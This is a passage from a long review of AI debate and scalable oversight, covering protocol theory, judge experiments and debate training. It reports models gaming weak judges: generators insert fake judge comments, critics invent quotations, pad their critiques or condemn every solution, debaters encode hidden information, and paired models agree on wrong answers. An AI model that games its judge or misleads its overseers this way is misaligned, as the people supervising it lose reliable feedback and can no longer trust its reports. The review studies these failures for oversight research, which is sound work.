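2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the subclaims could reverse the conclusion. If the argument is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
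4. After an agreed number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person gives the same answer.

Suppose Alice is defending a statistical assumption in a research paper, and everyone agrees to accept it if most published papers on the subject support it and are correct. Alice claims that two thirds meet both conditions. If there is no such majority, at most half of the papers do, so Alice must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. These are all among the two thirds she cites, so if Bob picks a cited paper at random, he has at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of finding a misreported one.

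Now suppose Alice cites 50 papers out of 99. One misreported paper would reverse the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Bob therefore objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers are sound. The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of cited papers.

| Papers Alice cites, out of 99 | Misreported papers needed for a false conclusion | Chance that a random check finds one | Sensitivity |
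|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure mathematicians developed to study how many parts of an input an algorithm has to look at. Suppose someone wants to reverse Alice's conclusion by making some subclaims false. To avoid detection, they choose which ones at random, keeping the chance that any particular subclaim is false as low as possible. If the best they can do still leaves at least one subclaim with a 1/4 chance of being false, the sensitivity is 4.

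For a majority vote, Bob should check each cited paper with equal probability, but other rules call for unequal probabilities. Suppose the conclusion needs both a majority of the 99 papers and one crucial experiment, and Alice again cites 66 papers. The sensitivity rises from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob should check the experiment about 20% of the time and otherwise check a cited paper chosen uniformly at random. If the conclusion is false, he then has at least a 20% chance of picking a false subclaim, whether the fault is in the experiment or the papers.

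### Why fewer checks are enough

Debate saves much more checking in a deeper tree. Suppose Alice's argument has three levels, with 99 subclaims at each step and a sensitivity of 4. To check the full tree, a person would have to judge 99³ = 970,299 leaves, the subclaims at the ends of the branches. If Alice's main answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, so he has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of reaching a false leaf.

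One debate would probably miss the error, so the judge needs to run many. The number needed is on the order of 64 times a logarithmic factor, which depends on the size of the question and allows for very high reliability. After 64 debates, the chance that Bob has never reached a false leaf is at most about 36%. After 300, it is below 1%. Three hundred human judgments are still a lot for one verdict, but far fewer than 970,299.

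Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not where the flaw is or whether there is one, so obfuscation does not help Alice. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Both are improvements on prover-estimator debate.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better under the same conditions. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the tree has d levels, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers about individual leaves to be right with probability 1 − ε. In the example, 90% reliability requires at least 52 answers. With fewer, the checker is always unlikely to examine some set of leaves where errors could reverse the conclusion. The count includes the judge's decisions and any predictions Bob makes of human judgment.

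This lower bound assumes that every leaf is a different question, and that the only way to learn what people would decide is to ask them, without using any pattern in their answers. Li and colleagues suggest that better methods would have to relax the second assumption. Judgments do tend to follow patterns. For example, a person who rejects one study for having no control group will probably reject others for the same reason. But anyone relying on such patterns would need some assurance that they hold for the leaves nobody checked.

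### Do true claims have robust arguments?

This helps only if Alice can find a robust enough argument. That seems realistic for claims that rest on many studies or witnesses, but much less so for a mathematical proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use debate for the rest.

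The clinic paper is a harder case because its conclusion is empirical but still depends on exact steps. A single decision in 6,000 lines of code, to delete the rows with blank outcomes, created the main result. Suppose Alice defends the code with 600 subclaims, each stating that ten lines are correct. If the conclusion needs all of them, the sensitivity is 600, and Bob can reject the argument even if the code is perfect.

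Alice could look for a more robust argument, for example by having nine other programs analyse the raw data and accepting the majority result. If all nine found a benefit, the sensitivity would be only 9/5 = 1.8. But if all nine deleted the blank outcomes, each would find a benefit, so every subclaim would be true even though the conclusion was false.

The protocol cannot detect this mistake, because it assumes the agreed rule gives the right conclusion whenever the subclaims are right. The majority vote on published papers has the same weakness. If journals rarely publish studies that find no effect, most of the literature could support a false claim. Li and colleagues require the rule to be easy for people to verify, but this may be difficult for the kinds of research that need debate.

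Robust arguments therefore seem unlikely to exist for most claims people care about. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that were either short or robust enough. Nobody seems to have measured how often a capable model could find a robust argument. Such a study would be useful even without a debate, since researchers could calculate the sensitivity of arguments that experts already accept.

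Where robust arguments do exist, the opponent may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. They design methods for a single model to prove to the judge that it carried out a computation correctly. If the result would stay the same even if up to 5% of the human answers were wrong, one version needs on the order of 1/0.05 = 20 spot checks. They suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

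Their method requires an exact description of the whole computation at the start, while Alice can build a tree of subclaims as the debate proceeds. Their method also cannot work for every computation, because if a result depends on every human answer being correct, the judge has to check them all.

### Are the final judgments correct?

The proofs treat the human judgments at the leaves as correct, but real judges make mistakes. Asking more people helps if the mistakes are random, but not if most people share the same misconception.

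Irving describes debate as a faster way of evaluating a large tree that people could in principle evaluate in full. If people are systematically biased, the full evaluation may be wrong, and a debate that reproduces it perfectly would then be wrong too. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving considers whether a protocol could tolerate some of these errors. Wei Dai replied by asking how anyone could determine the error rate to allow for, since many of the questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's judgments.

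A robust argument gives some protection against the judge's errors. If Alice correctly cites 66 of 99 papers, the judge could wrongly reject 16 of them without reversing the conclusion. This protection weakens in a deeper tree. Suppose there are three levels, each with the same majority rule and 66 supporting subclaims out of 99. Getting 17 of the 66 wrong at the top level is enough to reverse the main conclusion, and each of those 17 errors requires 17 errors at the level below, and so on. So errors on 4,913 (17³) of the 287,496 (66³) supporting leaves, or about 1.7%, can reverse the main conclusion.

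Random mistakes at that rate would almost never form such a harmful pattern, but shared misconceptions could, because they affect similar questions in the same way. A dishonest Alice would also have reason to build the argument from subclaims that people wrongly accept. Recchia and colleagues' experiments on confirmation bias make this a practical concern.

Leaves can also be harder to judge than they look. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow it down to one short inference that still contains technical terms the judge does not understand. The judge may be able to follow its logical form anyway, just as anyone can accept that if all blickets are red and this is a blicket, then it is red. Irving and colleagues do not know how well people would do this, or whether a debater could slip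 in a step that only looks logical.

Even if every judgment is correct, the guarantee covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly while pursuing another aim. A correct answer usually has many true arguments for it, and a debater can choose the ones that also influence what the judge believes about something else.

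Their mathematical example uses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates probabilities. The judge must tolerate small differences between these estimates and the raters' answers, so Alice can make each estimate slightly too high or too low without losing. The direction of the differences can carry information about a question that is not part of the debate, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also look for estimates that are consistently too high or too low over many rounds. This makes persistent bias harder to hide, but requires more work from the judge and does not stop Alice from choosing which true arguments to present.

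## Do opposing arguments improve the judge's verdict?

The proofs about debate assume that the debaters always make the best possible statement. Experiments have to use the debaters available, who were people at first and later language models instructed to argue a side. None of the experiments below trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, so the results are evidence about how well arguments inform a judge, but not about what a model would learn from being rewarded for winning.

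The results depend heavily on what researchers compare debate with. One baseline is a judge who answers alone. The most common is consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer without an opponent. Researchers usually assign the consultant an answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, however capable the consultant is.

### Stories the judge has not read

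Early experiments mostly used QuALITY, the story comprehension test from the 2022 sandwiching experiment. The debaters knew the story, and the judge had to rely on what they said about it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not make judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

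Debate first showed a clear benefit when the debaters were human. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after a consultancy with one. With AI debaters the figures were 78% and 80%, which did not differ significantly. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in the human debates.

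Stronger models did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a tool that marked which of their quotes appeared in the story, and told judges to trust only the marked quotes.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing. This made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where the model has no opponent.

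However, a judge who can read the story needs a debate less. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. On the three sets with an article hidden from the judge in debates, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all four did best when they could read the article.

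On the other six sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat assigned consultancy, but it rarely beat a judge working alone. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

Much of the early benefit therefore seems to have come from debaters passing on evidence to the judge. That is useful when an artefact is too long to read, but it doesn't show that opposing arguments help a judge assess material it can already see.

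### When the model chooses its own answer

Assigned consultancy is also an unrealistic baseline, because a deployed model would normally defend its own answer, as the consultant does in open consultancy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the open consultant's answer was right on 84% of the text questions without a hidden article, so a judge could score 84% on them by always agreeing.

Judges mostly agreed with the consultant, which convinced them about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges noticed far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was no higher than with open consultancy, and often lower.

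Debate may still be the better choice for training. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 84 are right. One judge accepts them all. Another rejects eight of the 16 wrong answers, but also ten of the right ones. The second judge is slightly less accurate, at 82%, but rewards only half as many wrong answers. Since training makes rewarded mistakes more common, that could be worth the loss of some good answers. (These judges are invented.)

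### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed both artificial features in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model has to defend an answer it would judge incorrect. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic based on the same model reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same procedure without the critic.

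The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 score for the verdict "correct" and the F1 score for "incorrect". This gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the invented example, the judge who accepts everything has F1 scores of 91% and 0%, so its macro-F1 is 46%. The judge who rejects some answers has F1 scores of 89% and 47%, so its macro-F1 is 68%, despite its lower accuracy.

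The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
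| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three of the five gains are statistically significant. A simpler prompt improved the consultancy baseline, which reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before.

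Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help:

- **The critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone.** In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good.
- **The judge must verify what the critic claims.** If the critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge should work through that input. The judges in the unsuccessful pairs often just summarised the critic's objection.

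Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more or whether one would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

A critic can have an advantage over the proposer without having one over the judge. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the unsuccessful pairs. Recursive reward modelling relies on this advantage, but here it did not guarantee that a helper could add anything to the judge's own assessment.

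Rebuttals added nothing measurable. Without them, judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For a single verdict, one critique and a judge that checked it were enough. Extra computation alone does not seem to explain the benefit, since a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the code problems.

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict alone would have worked about as well. Judges that check claims might be more useful against a critic that tries to mislead them, but no critic in this experiment had to argue against its own view.

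### Are people or models better judges?

People often start with an opinion, which a debate has to overcome. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. The debaters could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while assigned consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

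After a debate, model judges given personas resembling the human participants scored 78.5%, while those without personas scored 69.8%, about the same as people.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about models. The study used debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements before reading a debate and again afterwards. One pair of statements, for example, was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

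| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

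The human result is encouraging, but people started below the 50% expected from guessing. A debate that only made them answer at random would have raised their accuracy by almost nine of the 16 points. However, their confidence was informative. When people reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate, 74% of their judgments were correct.

The table also doesn't show that people are better judges than models. All the models except Gemma were far more accurate than people even after the debate, probably because they already knew many of the facts. This left these models little room to improve.

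Carro and colleagues instructed half of the judges to hold a false general belief and the other half a true one, to give the models something to correct. Debate then raised the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did not significantly help the other three large models. A model told to believe something may simply keep following that instruction, so these results are weak evidence about how models revise their own beliefs.

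### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. When human judges decided by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

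Voting did not significantly help panels of models, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion helped only panels of different models. With seven judges, it raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In the panels of copies, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also used different personas, so the benefit may not come from the different models alone.

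### Winning without better evidence

A debater can also gain an advantage from the way it presents an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about four detective stories, in which one model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers had a model rewrite one side's speeches using one of four tactics:

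- exploiting anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first
- adding length
- using logical fallacies
- using technical jargon

The tactics were applied equally to the right side and the wrong side, and 369 people each judged one debate. On average, the tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

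The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The result therefore applies to tactics selected because they worked, and the tactics in ordinary debates may be weaker.

Speaking order may matter even more. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so differences between the stories could explain some of this gap.

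Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a tactic, and they chose that side less often than the other participants did (48% compared with 63%). Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Directing judges towards such evidence might help, but the study did not test this. People who reason better may simply be more likely to mention physical evidence.

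### Locating the disagreement

The models could instead try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents such a method. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each identifies the *crux*, the premise or step of reasoning that explains why, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five turns, and a weaker model judges the transcript.

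The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. The table shows average accuracy for two pairs of models and two weak judges. The last row gives the initial accuracy of the stronger model in each pair.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
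| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger model | 64.6% |

The judge appears to do far better with debate than alone, but picking one of the two models' answers at random would score 50%. The debates seem to have helped mainly by narrowing the judge's options to two.

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but on average across the two pairs of models, it did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger model. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it scored 67.6%, while always trusting Kimi would have scored 64.9%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, while always trusting Claude would have scored 64.4%. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its turns, often from right to wrong.

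The judge had little influence on these results. The two models agreed at least 96% of the time, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The judge almost never caught the error when both models agreed on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap". Jiang and colleagues assume that the models try to find the truth. Two models that wanted to mislead the judge could do so by agreeing on a wrong answer.

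With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, possibly because these judges could learn something from the conflicting arguments. It might be better for the models to identify the crux together and for the judge to decide it.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies differ in ways that explain some of their conflicting results.

| Study | Could the judge see the evidence? | Who chose the sides? | Judges | Result of debate |
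|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | Not the full text | Researchers | People | No benefit |
| Michael and colleagues | Only quotes | Researchers | People | Beat consultancy with human debaters only |
| Khan and colleagues | Only quotes | Researchers | Both | Beat consultancy and judging alone |
| Kenton and colleagues | On six of nine sets | Researchers or the model | Models | Beat assigned consultancy, but judging alone mainly when evidence was hidden |
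| Rahman and colleagues | Only what debaters cited | Researchers | Both | Beat consultancy with human judges |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes | The models | Models | Beat open consultancy in three of five pairs |
| Carro and colleagues | No source text | Researchers | Both | Helped people, mixed for models |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | The models' first answers | Models | Worse than two separate consultants |

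Hiding evidence from the judge explains most of the difference between the results of Khan and colleagues and those of Kenton and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues also found the same contrast within their own study. It can't explain why the 2022 debates failed, because those judges hadn't read the full text either. Verified quotes may partly explain why later debates worked better.

Another apparent conflict comes from comparing debate with different baselines. Debate can beat assigned consultancy without beating a judge who works alone, because an assigned consultant misleads the judge half the time.

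When the evidence is visible, the gap in ability between helper and judge may matter most. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when this gap is moderate. A judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a very weak judge cannot follow their arguments. This fits the study by Kenton and colleagues, which paired the same debaters with judges of different strength and found poor results for both the strongest and the weakest. It fits human judges less well, since they improved even though they probably knew far less than the debaters. But people and models differ in more than ability, so the gap alone may not explain why their results differ.

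Extra rounds added little in these studies. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues found much the same for rebuttals. These results seem to contradict the theory of debate, in which later rounds narrow the dispute to something the judge can check, but the experiments used short questions and free-form speeches, so a debater could name the decisive flaw immediately. They provide little evidence about debates over a codebase or a research paper, where finding the flaw might take many steps.

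### Designing a fairer test

In their AAAI 2026 paper on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy and simple deference to the model as baselines. In their pilot study, people who talked with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. This difference is weak evidence for debate, because GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time and deferring to it would have been more accurate.

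Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. The human studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues are not such tests, because both assigned the consultant a side instead of letting the consultant choose.

A test should also check whether the judge found the real flaw. In the clinic example, a judge might reject the paper because of its writing. The verdict would be right, but rewarding the policy on that basis would teach it to write better without correcting the problem of the deleted appointments. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), another AAAI paper, provides material for such tests in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. For most of the flawed solutions, experts have marked where the error is or described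 it.

On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as several other models at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in only 40% of these arguments, and the human baseline was 26%. A debate experiment that records only the verdict would count all of them as successes.

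## What happens when a model is trained on this feedback?

The debaters in those experiments were not trained on the judge's verdicts, and Elasky and colleagues say they did not study the value of debate in training. Training can make a judge's rare mistakes common. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem it cannot solve, and the judge wrongly passes only the one that ends with "I have confirmed this by a second method". Training then reinforces only that solution. After enough problems, most solutions may end with that sentence, and the judge would then be less accurate even though it has not changed.

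A critic could warn the judge about the sentence. But if the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge, it too may learn to exploit the judge's errors.

### A generator and a critic with opposite rewards

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the AIME, a difficult American math competition for school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. It could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and quickly passed it.

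1. The policy, acting as generator, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. If a share r of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the generator earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. Six acceptances give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

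The policy learns from both roles. After training, developers would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in the team's blog post of the same name.

For comparison, the researchers trained the policy with the judge alone and, separately, with a program that checked each answer against the known solution. In the debate and judge-only runs compared here, they used the known solutions only to measure the results.

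### Measuring the judge's reliability

Plain accuracy can hide how badly a judge is doing when most answers are right. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, and FN is the number of right answers that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers that it rejects.

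Suppose a policy gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. At first, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and six of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 87% and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.69. After the policy learns to sound convincing, the judge accepts 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 75%, but the MCC falls to 0.33.

In the experiment, when the policy trained with the judge alone, the MCC fell steadily, and the reward kept rising even after true accuracy peaked and began to decline. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

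| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers, based on the unrounded figures: (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67.

### Why stability matters more than two points

The two-point gain is small. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

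The stability is more useful in practice, because the exact stopping point matters much less if accuracy stays near its peak. Developers can find the peak only if they have an answer key, and with one they would not need the judge. If they were training a model to write research papers, they would see only the reward, which in the judge-only runs kept rising after accuracy had started to fall, so they would probably stop too late.

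Some of this stability could come from slower training. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Both would delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. A judge-only run at the same pace would help separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic.

The generator's behaviour does suggest that the critic made a difference. With the judge alone, the generator learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator did not use these tricks late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

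### The critic can hack the judge too

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques kept getting longer. The critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this result unless developers restrict the players. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator must prepare for any attack.

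The word limits prevented the collapse, but they may also prevent useful criticism. A critic could point out the deleted appointments in the clinic paper in 150 words, but might need more to explain a subtle error in a long proof.

Even with the limits, the critic did not become honest. In most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because confirming a solution earned it almost no reward. It pointed out steps the generator had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a misleading critic as long as the generator's first answer improves, though they consider the critic's judge hacking one of the method's main drawbacks.

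Other ways of making the judge's task easier failed. When the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one, accuracy peaked lower than with the judge alone and then fell faster. Showing the judge two solutions to compare also led to faster hacking.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues consider it essential because, in their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping the most successful. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

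### A weaker judge needed a reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With one critique, its verdicts were less reliable than the normal judge's. Letting the generator reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with a critique and no reply. A reply made no difference with the normal judge, which may partly explain why extra rounds added so little in the experiments without training.

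The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator replied in capital letters with its own accusations. The generator's solutions still improved, but it is hard to predict whether they would improve on tasks where bluffing is harder to detect.

In another test, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at a similar level. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that had learned to mislead might behave differently from one following a prompt.

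### Why did another team's critics mislead the judge?

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics, with less encouraging results. Qwen3-30B-A3B served as both the generator, which wrote solutions, and the critic, which criticised them. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the solutions. As training continued, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms. When it had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when the generator could no longer reply.

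The solutions still became more accurate, which is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more on average. But the reward becomes a poor guide to quality, and if a critic succeeded equally often against correct and wrong solutions, the reward would provide no useful signal.

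Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and has the last word. Google DeepMind's main experiment had the same two rules, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves. Kenton and colleagues instead blame the choice of problems, most of which the Qwen model could already solve and judge before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to report and can win mainly by misleading the judge.

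That is plausible, but there is more direct evidence that the word limits matter, because Google DeepMind's critics also took over without them. The strength of the judge probably matters as well. Wells and colleagues saw the same problem develop more slowly with a stronger judge, and the critic's bluffs easily swayed Google DeepMind's weakened judge. An experiment that changed one of these factors at a time would be more informative than comparing two studies that differ in all of them.

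Debate rules that are better in theory may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, the method designed to withstand obfuscated arguments. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives on reasoning tasks with long texts.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking?

Weakening the judge made hacking faster in the Google DeepMind experiment. This may be because the gap between policy and judge had grown, or because any policy can easily fool a poor judge. Haosen Wang tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), using 12 combinations of small policies and judges on school mathematics problems.

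The study measured the share of the judge's initial safeguards that training had removed:

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and f is the share it accepts later. If the share rises from 20% to 60%, h is 0.5, meaning that half of the wrong answers the judge would have caught now get through.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up with a lower h (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The size gap between judge and policy did not predict the speed of hacking in two comparisons chosen in advance. In one, training with a judge 6.3 times the size of its policy reached an h of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than training with a judge 4.9 times the size. However, 12 combinations of judge and policy were too few to statistically separate the effect of the judge's initial accuracy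 from that of the size gap. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges overseeing much stronger models.

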